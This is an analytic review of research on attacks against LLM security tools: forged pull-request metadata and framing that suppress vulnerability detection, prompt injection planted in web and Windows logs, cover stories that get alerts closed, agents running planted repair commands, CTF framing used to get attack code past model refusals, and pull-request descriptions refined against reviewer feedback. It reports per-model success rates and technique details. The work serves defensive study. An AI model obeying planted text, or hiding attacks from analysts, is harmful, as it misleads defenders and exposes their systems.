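Shahriar and colleagues sorted the 14 most common types of flaw in their C and C++ set into those that need reasoning and those with visible patterns. The author cue shifted recall by an average of 17.0 points for the first group and 8.6 for the second. The cue about earlier results shifted it by 16.8 and 10.5 points. The author cue affected division by zero the most, at 24.3 points, and releasing the same memory twice the least, at 5.0. Strong framing largely erased the difference between the groups. The sentence about avoiding delays and its counterpart about breaches produced an average gap of 25.7 points for flaws that need reasoning and 24.8 for those with visible patterns, so a strong enough cue can hide obvious flaws too.

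These averages count rises and falls alike, so a large average means that a verdict is easy to change, but not necessarily that the flaw is easy to hide. The grouping also involved judgement. The two researchers who did it disagreed about race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and eventually put them with the visible patterns.

Research on anchoring outside security supports the explanation. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a misleading number typically had no effect on gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, when the question was about common knowledge, but the model roughly repeated the number when asked about an invented quantity. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while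 confident models could resist them even when wrong. An attacker therefore has a chance of changing a model's verdict when the model is right about a subtle flaw but has low confidence.

### An attack that changes only the metadata

Shahriar and colleagues simulated a scanner that reads a pull request along with its code to test whether an attacker could exploit these effects. The attacker is a contributor who has permission to add code to the project (commit access) and can forge the author's identity. The attacker doesn't know which model the scanner uses, can't see its verdicts and doesn't write instructions to it.

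The attack forged three kinds of metadata and left the code alone. It used a well-known maintainer's name and email address, a description that mentioned the cost of false alarms, and a commit message listing checks that the code had supposedly passed. The researchers first recorded which vulnerable functions each model flagged without metadata. They then added the forged metadata to those functions and counted how many the model now labelled safe:

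| Model | Author only | Framing only | Earlier checks only | All three | All three, weak warning | All three, strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 22% | 77% | 67% | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| LLaMA 4 | 23% | 64% | 43% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 92% | 53% | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 15% | 90% | 28% | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 4% | 50% | 49% | 75% | 64% | 39% |
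| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 25% | 6% | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6% | 32% | 10% | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 21% | 25% |

The headline figure of 97% comes from one open model. Claude lost only 16% of its detections to the same attack. Framing alone was more effective against Claude than that attack or any pairing of two cues, so an attacker who doesn't know the model can't assume that adding reassuring cues will help.

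The attacker is assumed to have commit access, but framing, the most effective single cue on every model, needs only a pull request description, which anyone who submits a change can write, including outsiders. The sentence in the description was true, since false alarms do hold up development, and it made no claim about the code, so no record could refute it.

The last two columns show defences that Shahriar and colleagues added to the scanner's instructions. The weak defence was an instruction to base the verdict only on the code and ignore metadata. The strong defence was a list of the metadata fields, with a warning that the submitter had written them and an instruction not to infer safety from any of them. The strong defence largely protected Gemini and GPT, but every open model still lost at least 39% of its detections. On Claude, both defences made the attack more successful.

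Reviewers for the IEEE security conference that accepted the paper pointed out that a scanner could instead remove the submitter's text before the verdict. Shahriar and colleagues, who did not test removal, replied that author names and branch names are easy to remove but usually allow the weakest attacks, while descriptions and commit messages allow the strongest and also explain what a change is for.

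The suppression figures don't show how much of the effect came from the forged text, because the baseline had no metadata and adding any description might have changed the verdicts. Many of the lost detections may also have been lucky guesses. In the main experiment, LLaMA 3.3 flagged 52% of vulnerable functions and 49% of harmless ones, which suggests that it flagged much of the vulnerable code without identifying the flaw.

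### Assurances and alarms

A general remark such as "marked safe" gives the model nothing specific to check. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested claims that a model could check by reading the code. They built a static analyser for C and C++ that lists each risky operation in a function, the conditions that protect it and any protection that is missing. They then falsified some of its notes, claiming either that a vulnerable function had the check it was missing (a false assurance) or that a repaired function lacked a check it had (a false alarm). The study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

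Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, so any difference came from the falsehood rather than from the presence of notes. False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%, while false alarms raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. In four of the seven models they added later, false assurances significantly lowered detection, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration.

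Accuracy alone can mislead here, because a model that flags nearly everything has little room to flag more. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards what it claimed, again relative to true notes:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

Across the seven later models, the assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift averaged −0.06. Assurances moved verdicts towards "safe", while alarms moved them slightly away from "vulnerable". The two shifts differed by an average of 0.16 after rounding (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Liu and Gao wrote down this prediction before running the seven models, but published the record only afterwards.

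The models' answers suggest that a model may accept a false assurance without checking it. deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. An alarm about a missing check gives the model something to look for, which in these tests was present, while an assurance suggests that no search is needed. When Liu and Gao asked the same model in a separate call to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could therefore usually refute a false assurance, but often didn't unless asked to check it. However, qwen-plus disputed assurances somewhat more often than alarms.

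The operator's prompt also encouraged the model to trust the notes by describing the analysis as "exact for this function's code", so a model that accepted them was relying on its operator's description. An outsider's commit message has no such endorsement, so the result applies most directly to mistaken or tampered output from a defender's own tools, or to a pipeline that passes on a submitter's claim as if it were such output.

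Liu and Gao argue that their result qualifies the threshold explanation, because if claims only changed how willing models are to flag code, models should follow assurances and alarms equally. That seems right for claims about specific lines, which can make a model start or stop looking for evidence. But they tested false assurances only on vulnerable functions and false alarms only on repaired ones, so they can't say whether assurances also make models wrongly flag fewer repaired functions, as a raised threshold would. The two explanations are compatible, since a general remark may move the threshold while a specific one may change which lines the model examines.

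Instructions were an unreliable remedy in this study too. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, a difference that was not statistically significant. A better remedy was a separate call that checked each note and showed the auditing model which ones the code contradicted. In a preplanned test, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and not significant.

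### Is it wrong to use context as evidence?

A new developer may make more mistakes than an expert, and code that failed an earlier scan is more likely to contain a flaw. A human reviewer would consider such facts too, so a changed verdict doesn't by itself show that a model has made an error.

Shahriar and colleagues accept this and give two replies. First, alarming context raised the false positive rate almost as much as recall, and models often justified the new flags with flaws that didn't exist. Closer inspection alone would not have raised the false positive rate, because a model would find nothing wrong with harmless code. Second, an expert's name doesn't remove a flaw from the code, yet reassuring context often made models miss flaws that they flagged without it.

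These replies count against the idea that context merely prompts a closer look. They are weaker against the idea that a reviewer who can't settle the question from the code relies on how likely a flaw is. If an honest source says that most of the code in a batch is vulnerable, such a reviewer should flag more of it and will raise more false alarms. Someone who trusts a good earlier scan will likewise miss a few flaws that the scan missed. A rise in both recall and the false positive rate is therefore consistent with sensible use of uncertain evidence as well as with bias.

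Other results are harder to defend as sensible use of evidence. On the C and C++ code, the open models' average recall gap was larger for a record of improving speed than for security credentials (24.2 points against 18.5). The security engineer's name made some models flag less and GPT 5.2 flag more, and if the name is evidence about the code, at least one of those reactions must be a mistake. Framing had the largest effect, even though it contains no information about the code. An operator may legitimately tell a scanner that false alarms are harmful, since the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but a person submitting code should not set that threshold.

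The source of a claim matters more than whether that kind of claim is relevant. A scan result is good evidence when the defender's own scanner produced it. The same words in a commit message are much weaker evidence, because an attacker can write them as easily as an honest contributor can. A claim is evidence of safety only to the extent that it accompanies safe code more often than malicious code. The experiments give little sign that models reliably make this distinction on their own. Even with the strong warning that the submitter had written the metadata, most models still missed many flaws that they had flagged when the metadata was absent.

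## Can text planted in logs make an attack look harmless?

Text planted in logs can make an attack look harmless, at least in tests. An attacker can send a request whose log entry contains both evidence of the attack and a false explanation of it, and some models then label the attack benign or leave it out of a summary. How often this works varies widely with the model, the task and the wording, and nearly all the evidence comes from simulated logs and demonstrations.

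### From the request to the model

An attacker could send a web server some database commands and add a sentence meant for the model to the end of the user agent. The model will read that sentence only if the server or firewall records it, the company's log store keeps it, and the LLM security tool selects that entry.

Getting text into a log rarely fails, because a log that altered requests would be poor evidence. Even a blocked request leaves its text behind, as Tenet, an Israeli security start-up, demonstrated at the DEF CON conference in August 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, a recommended security setting at Cloudflare, a company that carries about a fifth of web traffic, blocks the bad request and then logs it word for word. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud storage logs also copy file names, request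 parameters and user agents as the client wrote them. It adds that decoys, the fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the exposure. An intruder who can write to a decoy can expect a defender to read the result.

Length limits on usernames may not keep long planted text out of logs. According to online documentation, Windows usernames can have at most 20 characters. But when a researcher at the security company LevelBlue attempted a login with 120 characters in each of the username and domain fields, the Windows log kept all 240. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* reports that Microsoft didn't consider this serious enough for an immediate fix. The login doesn't need to succeed, since Windows logs failed attempts too.

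The log store may then shorten, split or rename fields. Pandey and Bhujang note that such changes could help or hinder an attacker, but their synthetic logs contained none. For his poster, Seymour studied a real company's pipeline. He listed the attacker-written fields that remain in a production log store, then tested separately whether text in each field reaches an AI agent and whether it steers the agent. Separate tests are useful because a failed attack may only mean that the model never received the text.

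Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* illustrates this in a test of five small open models. The user agent of one log entry contained an instruction to refer readers of the summary to the attacker's email address. The tool first searched the logs for entries relevant to the analyst's question and gave the model only what it found. Out of 2,250 runs, 362 (16.1%) produced the result the attacker wanted, but the rate depended heavily on the number of logs:

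| Logs searched | One planted entry | Several planted entries | One planted entry worded like a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (search missed it) |
| 100 | 0% (search missed it) | 1.2% | 0% |

Two of the zeros therefore don't show whether the models would have followed the planted text. In the other two, the models received the text every time and didn't follow it. A tool that gives its model a few highly relevant entries, as analysts usually want, seems to be the easier target.

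I would not put much weight on the exact pattern, though.

 

In each condition for which the report gives a figure, the search found the planted entry either every time or never, which suggests that each condition used one fixed set of logs. If so, repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary on those logs, but not whether the results would hold for other logs. The test also measured whether a summary would send readers to the wrong address, not whether it would hide an attack.

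### What remains in the summary

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* follows a single web request all the way to a summary. The researcher, from the company's SpiderLabs team, added an instruction to the user agent to replace the source address and not mention the change. The model's only task was to summarise the log:

| Field | Log entry | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The true address | A false address that the attacker chose |
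| Time, page, response code, response size | Correct | Correct |
| User agent | Browser name followed by the instruction | Part of the browser name, without the instruction |

The source address is one of the fields that a remote attacker can't write, so the log stayed accurate. But an analyst who read only the summary would have looked for the wrong machine and not seen the instruction. The same trick worked through the requested web address, the username in a failed remote login, and the Windows fields. In the Windows case, the summary also named a payroll computer as the source. The model then recommended investigating the false address.

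These are single demonstrations on models that LevelBlue doesn't name, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. They also rely on instructions rather than false claims about the activity.

### Why summaries can fail when labels don't

Pandey and Bhujang compared labels with summaries directly. For each task they generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection, password guessing and scanning. They added planted text to one randomly chosen attacker-writable field of each attack entry and left the 80 harmless entries alone. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. Without any defence, the planted text had these success rates:

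| Planted text | Attack labelled benign | Summary spoiled | No action recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority claim, usually with an instruction | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Structural mimicry | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Command that looks encoded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 68% is 82 of the 120 attacks, and the larger figures have a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points. The experiment had no condition without planted text, which would normally make it hard to tell deception from ordinary mistakes. But when the planted text was encoded-looking commands, no attack got past the model in any task. GPT-4o-mini could evidently recognise these attacks, so the other kinds of text probably caused most of the failures.

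A summary counted as spoiled if it followed the planted instruction, omitted the attack, or described the activity as harmless when the log showed otherwise. Structural mimicry spoiled 96% of summaries, yet by Pandey and Bhujang's count none of them contained an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that checked for that label would have missed them all. That count is hard to reconcile with the paper's own example, in which the model's output describes the traffic as routine and states that it "has been classified as benign".

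A model labelling a log makes one decision, and an obvious SQL injection strongly favours one answer. To write a summary, the model must also decide which facts matter, what to leave out and how certain to sound. The summary can therefore mislead the analyst without denying that an attack took place. Planting a forged end of the log followed by a forged conclusion adds to the problem, because summaries normally include a conclusion.

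Part of the gap between summaries and labels comes from the scoring, which counted three kinds of failure for summaries and only one for labels. False authority claims worked better against labels than against summaries. Without structural mimicry, attacks had a slightly higher average success rate against labels (23%) than against summaries (19%). The finding that summaries are more vulnerable is based on one kind of planted text and one model.

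GPT-4o-mini is a poor guide to other models. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research on prompt injection, which predicted that direct commands would suppress 92% of attacks, but the rate with GPT-4o-mini was 0%. That research was on earlier models, so findings on GPT-4o-mini could be just as wrong for models released two years later.

### Tests on other and newer models

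*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. The success rate covers attempts to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information and take over the output, so it can't be compared directly with the 68% suppression rate above. The researchers also split the planted text across several log entries, so that each fragment would look harmless to a filter checking one entry at a time. The models still combined the fragments, and 76.4% of these attacks succeeded.

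However, fixed instructions planted in logs had almost no effect in a test on a frontier model from 2026. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the logs of a large technology company and had two Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, decide which alerts to close. The system had some defense, since the prompt told the models to treat every field as untrusted data. Instructions planted in fields that an attacker could write to made flash-lite close one attack that it would otherwise have kept open, and had no such effect on Gemini 4.

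Canale then used another model as an attacker that could adapt its text after each attempt. The model wrote text for fields an attacker would control, such as a program's path, its command line, a user agent or a written justification, and received only the verdict. Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 attacks without any planted text. Of the other 27, the attacker got 6 closed at the first attempt and 15 within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 attacks without planted text, and the attacker got another 4 closed at the first attempt but no more in the next three.

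The text that worked consisted of cover stories that claimed authority and purpose, and the warning about untrusted data didn't stop them. One described a debugging program as authorised by the operations team for an urgent repair, another made a command look like a routine health check, and a third cited a ticket number. Most real attackers wouldn't learn whether the tool had closed an alert, so they would need a copy of the model to practise on.

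The samples are small, so four attacks out of 24 is only a rough estimate for Gemini 4. Canale also reports a run with no adaptive attacker, in which the models triaged every alert. In that run, Gemini 4 left 12 of 39 detected attacks without an open alert, and flash-lite left 17. Models can miss more attacks through ordinary misjudgement than because of planted text, so a team that tests only for deception may overlook the larger problem.

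Closing one alert also doesn't always hide an attack. Canale's complete pipeline sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. In a test of that pipeline with Gemini 4 as the judge, the adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert for two of them, but both had set off other alerts that the attacker's text didn't reach.

### Agents that collect their own evidence

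An agent that investigates a computer can pick up planted text from many places besides web logs. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 conference, Nakajima attacked an agent connected to Velociraptor, a tool that collects forensic evidence from machines. He put the text in the settings of a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts at set times. In a second scenario, the agent looked up a suspicious web server controlled by the attacker, and the server's reply contained the planted text.

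Velociraptor's results reached the model in JSON, a format that uses brackets and quotation marks to separate items. Nakajima's text imitated the end of one item and the start of another. It then claimed to come from a security administrator and told the agent to report that it had found no threat. Because the text combined imitated JSON, a false claim of authority and a command, the results can't show which of them influenced the agent.

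He ran the scheduled-task attack 50 times for each combination of four models and four requests from the analyst, 800 runs in all:

| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 flash-lite | Gemini 2.5 flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact JSON answer | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

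Changing the analyst's wording moved Qwen3's rate from 0% to 100%. Nakajima attributes the low rates in the first row to the strict output format, which leaves little room for a planted sentence. That is plausible, but the request differed in other ways too. It listed warning signs to look for, and its sample answer called the machine suspicious because of an update program in an odd location. The attacker's task also ran an update program, so a model could have reached the right verdict partly by copying the example. A fair test would use a sample answer with a neutral or harmless verdict.

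### Agents that act on what they read

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that look for faults in cloud systems and can run commands to fix them. Shah planted text in the logs that posed as an official repair procedure, to see whether the agents would carry it out. The results show how far models treat text in logs as authoritative, but they are indirect evidence about hiding attacks, because nobody asked the agents to judge whether activity was malicious.

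Shah wrote 32 attack texts and 10 harmless controls and placed them in realistic logs and error reports on Amazon's cloud service. Eight models from seven providers read each text five times under each of three prompts. One prompt allowed the model to investigate and fix problems, one told it only to report, and one urged it to apply fixes directly. The test software intercepted every command before it could run.

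*LogJack* separates obeying the text from being influenced by it. The hijack rate counts trials in which the agent's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one. The influence rate counts trials with any dangerous command. These are the results when the agent was allowed to fix problems:

| Model | Hijack rate (95% confidence interval) | Influence rate | Dangerous commands on harmless controls |
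|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) | 19.4% | 0% |

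Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in about a fifth of the trials. It ran none on the harmless control logs, which suggests that the planted text influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6's results don't suggest this, because its influence rate was no higher than its rate on the controls. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the control trials, where no attacker was involved.

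Models sometimes noticed an attack and still acted on it. Sonnet flagged planted text in 115 of 160 trials and Opus in 128, but both sometimes went on to run dangerous commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one planted command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and ran the rest.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Shah calculated them as if the 160 trials were independent, but the trials were five repetitions of each of 32 texts, and a model tends to react to the same text in the same way. GPT-4o resisted one obvious override in all five trials and obeyed a text that cited a made-up procedure number in all five. The results are therefore weaker evidence about other texts than the intervals suggest. Shah also identified dangerous commands by matching patterns and never checked how accurate this was.

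Hijack rates also depended heavily on the prompt. When it told the agent only to report, Llama's rate fell to 30.0%, Gemini's to 1.9%, and every other model's to below 1%. This instruction protects the company's systems from harmful commands, but the lower rates don't show that the agent's reports were accurate.

Procedure numbers and log formatting also made the text hard for filters to recognise. Microsoft's prompt-injection detector caught one of the 32 attack texts and Google's caught none, but both detected the same texts without the surrounding log formatting.

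### When the attacker can refine the text

Sonnet 4.6 ran none of Shah's planted commands in *LogJack*, but Tenet's demonstration shows that this doesn't guarantee the model will resist other planted text. The user-agent field of the blocked request contained text that looked like a scanner's report of a fault in the company's domain settings. When asked to review the blocked requests, an agent "fixed" the fault by pointing the domain at the attacker's server and reported the matter as resolved. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, this succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code, a coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6.

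The two tests used different agent software and tasks, so wording alone may not explain the gap. But in a laboratory test, Tenet also had one AI session refine an attack against another, using each refusal to find wording the target would accept, while Shah's texts were fixed in advance. Tenet sells protection against such attacks, and its 90% success rate comes from a demonstration. Both are reasons to treat that figure as a sign of what a determined attacker can achieve rather than as a typical rate.

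In another part of the demonstration, Tenet, acting as the attacker, sent a false error report to Sentry, a service that collects software faults. Sentry's AI agent read the report and repeated its suggested repair as the agent's own finding. A second agent trusted the finding, which did not show that the repair came from the report, and ran the attacker's program. A triage tool has the same weakness if the model call that decides the verdict reads only a summary.

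Similar attacks work on agents that run data centres. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which specially written requests left misleading records, which led the agents to compromise the systems they managed.

### Competition labels in real attacks

Real attackers have sent user agents that look like deceptive context, though the text may have had another purpose. *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026) describes attacks that the security company Sysdig recorded that year. The user agents contained the abbreviation "CTF", for "capture the flag", a competition in which participants break into practice systems. Many also named the target program and the catalogue number of the vulnerability under attack. Some of the attackers went on to use stolen cloud credentials.

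A defender could read the label as a claim that the activity is only part of a competition. Clark's main explanation is that the message was meant for the attacker's own AI assistant. Most commercial models refuse to write attack code for use against real targets, so the attacker tells the assistant that the code is for a competition. The assistant then copies words from the prompt into the code, including into the user agent string, and the attacker uses the code unchanged.

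The best evidence for this is that the labels also appeared where they would be useless as a disguise. One attacker created accounts with passwords that contained the abbreviation, and others put similar labels in the names of access keys and login sessions. A vulnerability number in a user agent is a poor disguise anyway, because ordinary programs almost never send one and a simple rule can search for it.

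Clark couldn't see the attackers' requests to their assistants, so the explanation is an inference. He also argues that several attackers arrived at the labels independently by making similar requests. That seems less convincing for the two attackers he discusses most, because they sent identical strings against several programs. A shared tool or cooperation between them would explain the exact matches more simply.

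The labels' effect on defenders' tools is unproven. Clark writes that the labels had no effect on how Sysdig classified the activity. Later in the same article, he says they led LLM-based analysis to treat the traffic as benign, but he doesn't name a model or report any test or count. Both statements could be true if they refer to different tools. Giving a model the same recorded requests with and without the labels could settle the question, but Clark doesn't report such an experiment.

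He does describe one attacker who clearly aimed such language at a victim's model. The attacker sent an exposed AI agent a message that presented a malicious command as an internal security check, and adapted the wording from a harmless test in the published description of the vulnerability. The attacker wanted the agent to run the command, so even this case doesn't show a real attacker using false context to get past an LLM security tool.

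## Can a pull request's description or comments hide a vulnerability?

A pull request's description or comments can hide a vulnerability from an AI reviewer, but ready-made reassurance rarely works against capable models. Text that the attacker has revised to answer the reviewer's objections works much better. In one test, it got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities approved. When other researchers tried the same method on newer reviewers, which could also run the code, it succeeded in at most 13 of 159 cases.

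### Telling the model that the code is safe

*When AI Agrees Too Much* first tested how a statement about code changes a model's verdict. The test set was 250 vulnerable files from open-source projects and their repaired versions, minus three files that contained no code. Six models judged the remaining 497 files under five prompts, for a total of 14,910 queries. One prompt was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the code was vulnerable, and two suggested or asserted that it was safe. The strongest assurance named the type of vulnerability in question and said that the code didn't have it.

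These are the shares of files that each model flagged under the neutral prompt and under the strongest assurance:

| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral | Vulnerable files, "safe" | Repaired files, neutral | Repaired files, "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
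| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's steep fall is misleading on its own, because its high detection rate came from flagging nearly every file, including the repaired ones. Five of the six models flagged at least 88% of the repaired files.

The researchers also read the models' explanations for every flag on a vulnerable file. Under the neutral prompt, most flags from every model except Opus 4.5 pointed to something other than the known vulnerability. When the prompt called the code safe, the remaining flags were more often correct. Multiplying the flag rate by the share of correct flags shows that Sonnet 4.5 identified the known vulnerability in about 41% of the vulnerable files under the neutral prompt and 44% when told the code was safe, while Opus 4.5 did so in about 52% and 55%. For these two models, the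 assurance therefore mainly removed flags that had not identified the known vulnerability.

GPT-4o-mini did lose correct findings after the assurance. With the neutral prompt, it raised 240 flags, and somewhat fewer than half were right. With the assurance, it correctly explained only 8 of the 247 vulnerabilities.

A flag raised for the wrong reason still has some value, because it may make somebody look at the file. Some flags on repaired files were also correct, since a quarter of the 240 sampled pointed to a real but unrelated bug, as did more than half of those from Opus 4.5. The figures for repaired files therefore overstate the false positive rate.

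Milder wording had little effect on most models. A suggestion that the code was secure lowered detection by less than two percentage points in four of them, but by 54 points in Claude 3.5 Haiku. All of these statements were in the operator's prompt, which an outside attacker can't edit, so the researchers next put their claims in pull requests.

### Thirty-three old vulnerabilities

The researchers chose 33 vulnerabilities that 20 open-source projects had already fixed, undid each fix, and submitted each reversal as a new pull request. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the pull requests in a local copy of the project, following the project's own review instructions. CodeRabbit, a commercial code-review service, reviewed the other 16. Both tools had one advantage, because the project's history still contained the original fix and sometimes a warning about why it mattered.

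Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16 when the description only named the changed files. Claude Code's one approval involved a vulnerability that affects only a setup the project advises against. CodeRabbit approved three pull requests because of a bug in the service, and rejected all three when the researchers imitated a fix for that bug.

The first attack used three kinds of stock text: claims that someone with authority had approved the change, claims that the code was correct, and false descriptions of what the change did. The researchers tried all eight combinations on each vulnerability, for 264 trials. Only one trial turned a rejection into an approval, and CodeRabbit rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews.

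Some claims made the reviewer more suspicious. Claude Code approved one change with the plain description but rejected it when the description claimed that the change added a protection it actually removed. In another case, its review said that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

Stock claims in a description can still help a vulnerable pull request pass weaker reviewers. *SEVRA-BENCH* pairs each of 150 reversed fixes with 15 kinds of description, making 2,250 pull requests. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, reviewed them all, and at least one model approved 1,062 (47%). Pull requests passed most often when the description claimed earlier approval, a bug fix or an expert's assessment, and much less often when it presented the change as tidying up. The code was the same under every description, so the difference comes from the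 text.

The 47% can't be compared directly with the results for Claude Code and CodeRabbit, because the *SEVRA-BENCH* reviewers' instructions didn't mention security. The benchmark also records whether a reviewer blocks a change for a valid security reason. A reviewer that rejects a vulnerable change over style or missing tests may approve it once the attacker fixes those problems. On the 1,062 harder cases, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave a valid security reason at rates above 80% for SQL injection and code injection. Their rates were 30% and 20% for flaws where a program uses memory it has already released.

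### Revising the description against the reviewer's feedback

The second attack in *When AI Agrees Too Much* used a language model to write a description for each change. The description relied on details of the code, not claims of authority. If the reviewer rejected the pull request, the model revised its text to answer the objections in the review, up to ten times, while the executable code stayed the same.

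| Description | Claude Code approved | CodeRabbit approved |
|---|---|---|
| Names the changed files only | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| Written for the change, first attempt | 8 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
| Revised against the reviewer's feedback | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |

In the end, 32 of the 33 changes (97%) passed. Four had passed without any deception, so the attack overturned 28 of 29 rejections. Claude Code approved 13 of its 17 changes within two revisions and all 17 within four. One description included what looked like a mathematical proof that the change couldn't expose private data, and Claude Code gave that change ten out of ten for security.

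The only attack that failed was a change that restored a function that runs text as program code. CodeRabbit flagged the function in every round, whatever the description said. The researchers attributed this to CodeRabbit's simpler reasoning, which also made it easier to fool in another case. There, it searched the code for the name of a safeguard and found the name in a false comment, so the comment didn't need to be persuasive to hide that the code was unprotected.

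Two control experiments indicate that most of the gain came from the feedback, not from chance differences between repeated reviews. When the researchers resubmitted each rejected pull request ten times with its plain description, Claude Code approved 4% of the submissions and CodeRabbit 8%. The researchers also took the 17 cases that had needed revision and generated ten new descriptions for each without showing the model any feedback. At least one description passed in 7 of the 17 cases, but none of these descriptions passed all five repeat reviews.

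The revised descriptions were more reliable but did not work every time. In five more reviews of each approved pull request, Claude Code approved it again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. The 97% therefore counts changes that passed at least once during rehearsal. If the project's real reviewer behaved exactly like the copy, about 23 of the 33 changes would pass on a single submission. That is still a very poor result for a security check, and an attacker could get more changes through by testing several descriptions repeatedly and submitting the most reliable one.

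### The same method against newer reviewers

*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several published attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers used 159 disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 projects and gave each attack up to five reviews. They counted an attack as successful only if the reviewer approved the change and they confirmed that the vulnerability still worked.

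| What the attacker wrote | Approved by Sonnet 5 | Approved by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Description revised against feedback | 13 of 159 (8.2%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| Five ready-made descriptions from *SEVRA-BENCH* | 7 of 159 (4.4%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| Code comment revised against feedback | 2 of 159 (1.3%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |

Even the 13 approvals may overstate the effect of persuasion. In another part of the study, Sonnet 5 approved 10 of the same 159 vulnerabilities on the first submission, with a neutral description and before the attacker had revised anything.

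Newer models may explain the drop from 97%, but the test setup also changed. These reviewers could run the code, whereas the researchers in the earlier test had refused Claude Code's requests to do so. The instructions also required reviewers to inspect every changed part independently and check that earlier concerns had been resolved. The attacker could revise only the title and description, while the earlier attack also used commit messages and comments. The smaller number of attempts probably matters less, since most successes against Claude Code came within two revisions.

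Another difference is that Gong and colleagues' attacker revised the text within one pull request, where the reviewer could read its own earlier objections, whereas the attacker in the earlier test tried out revisions on a private copy. The results on newer reviewers therefore don't show how well they would resist a description already revised several times in private.

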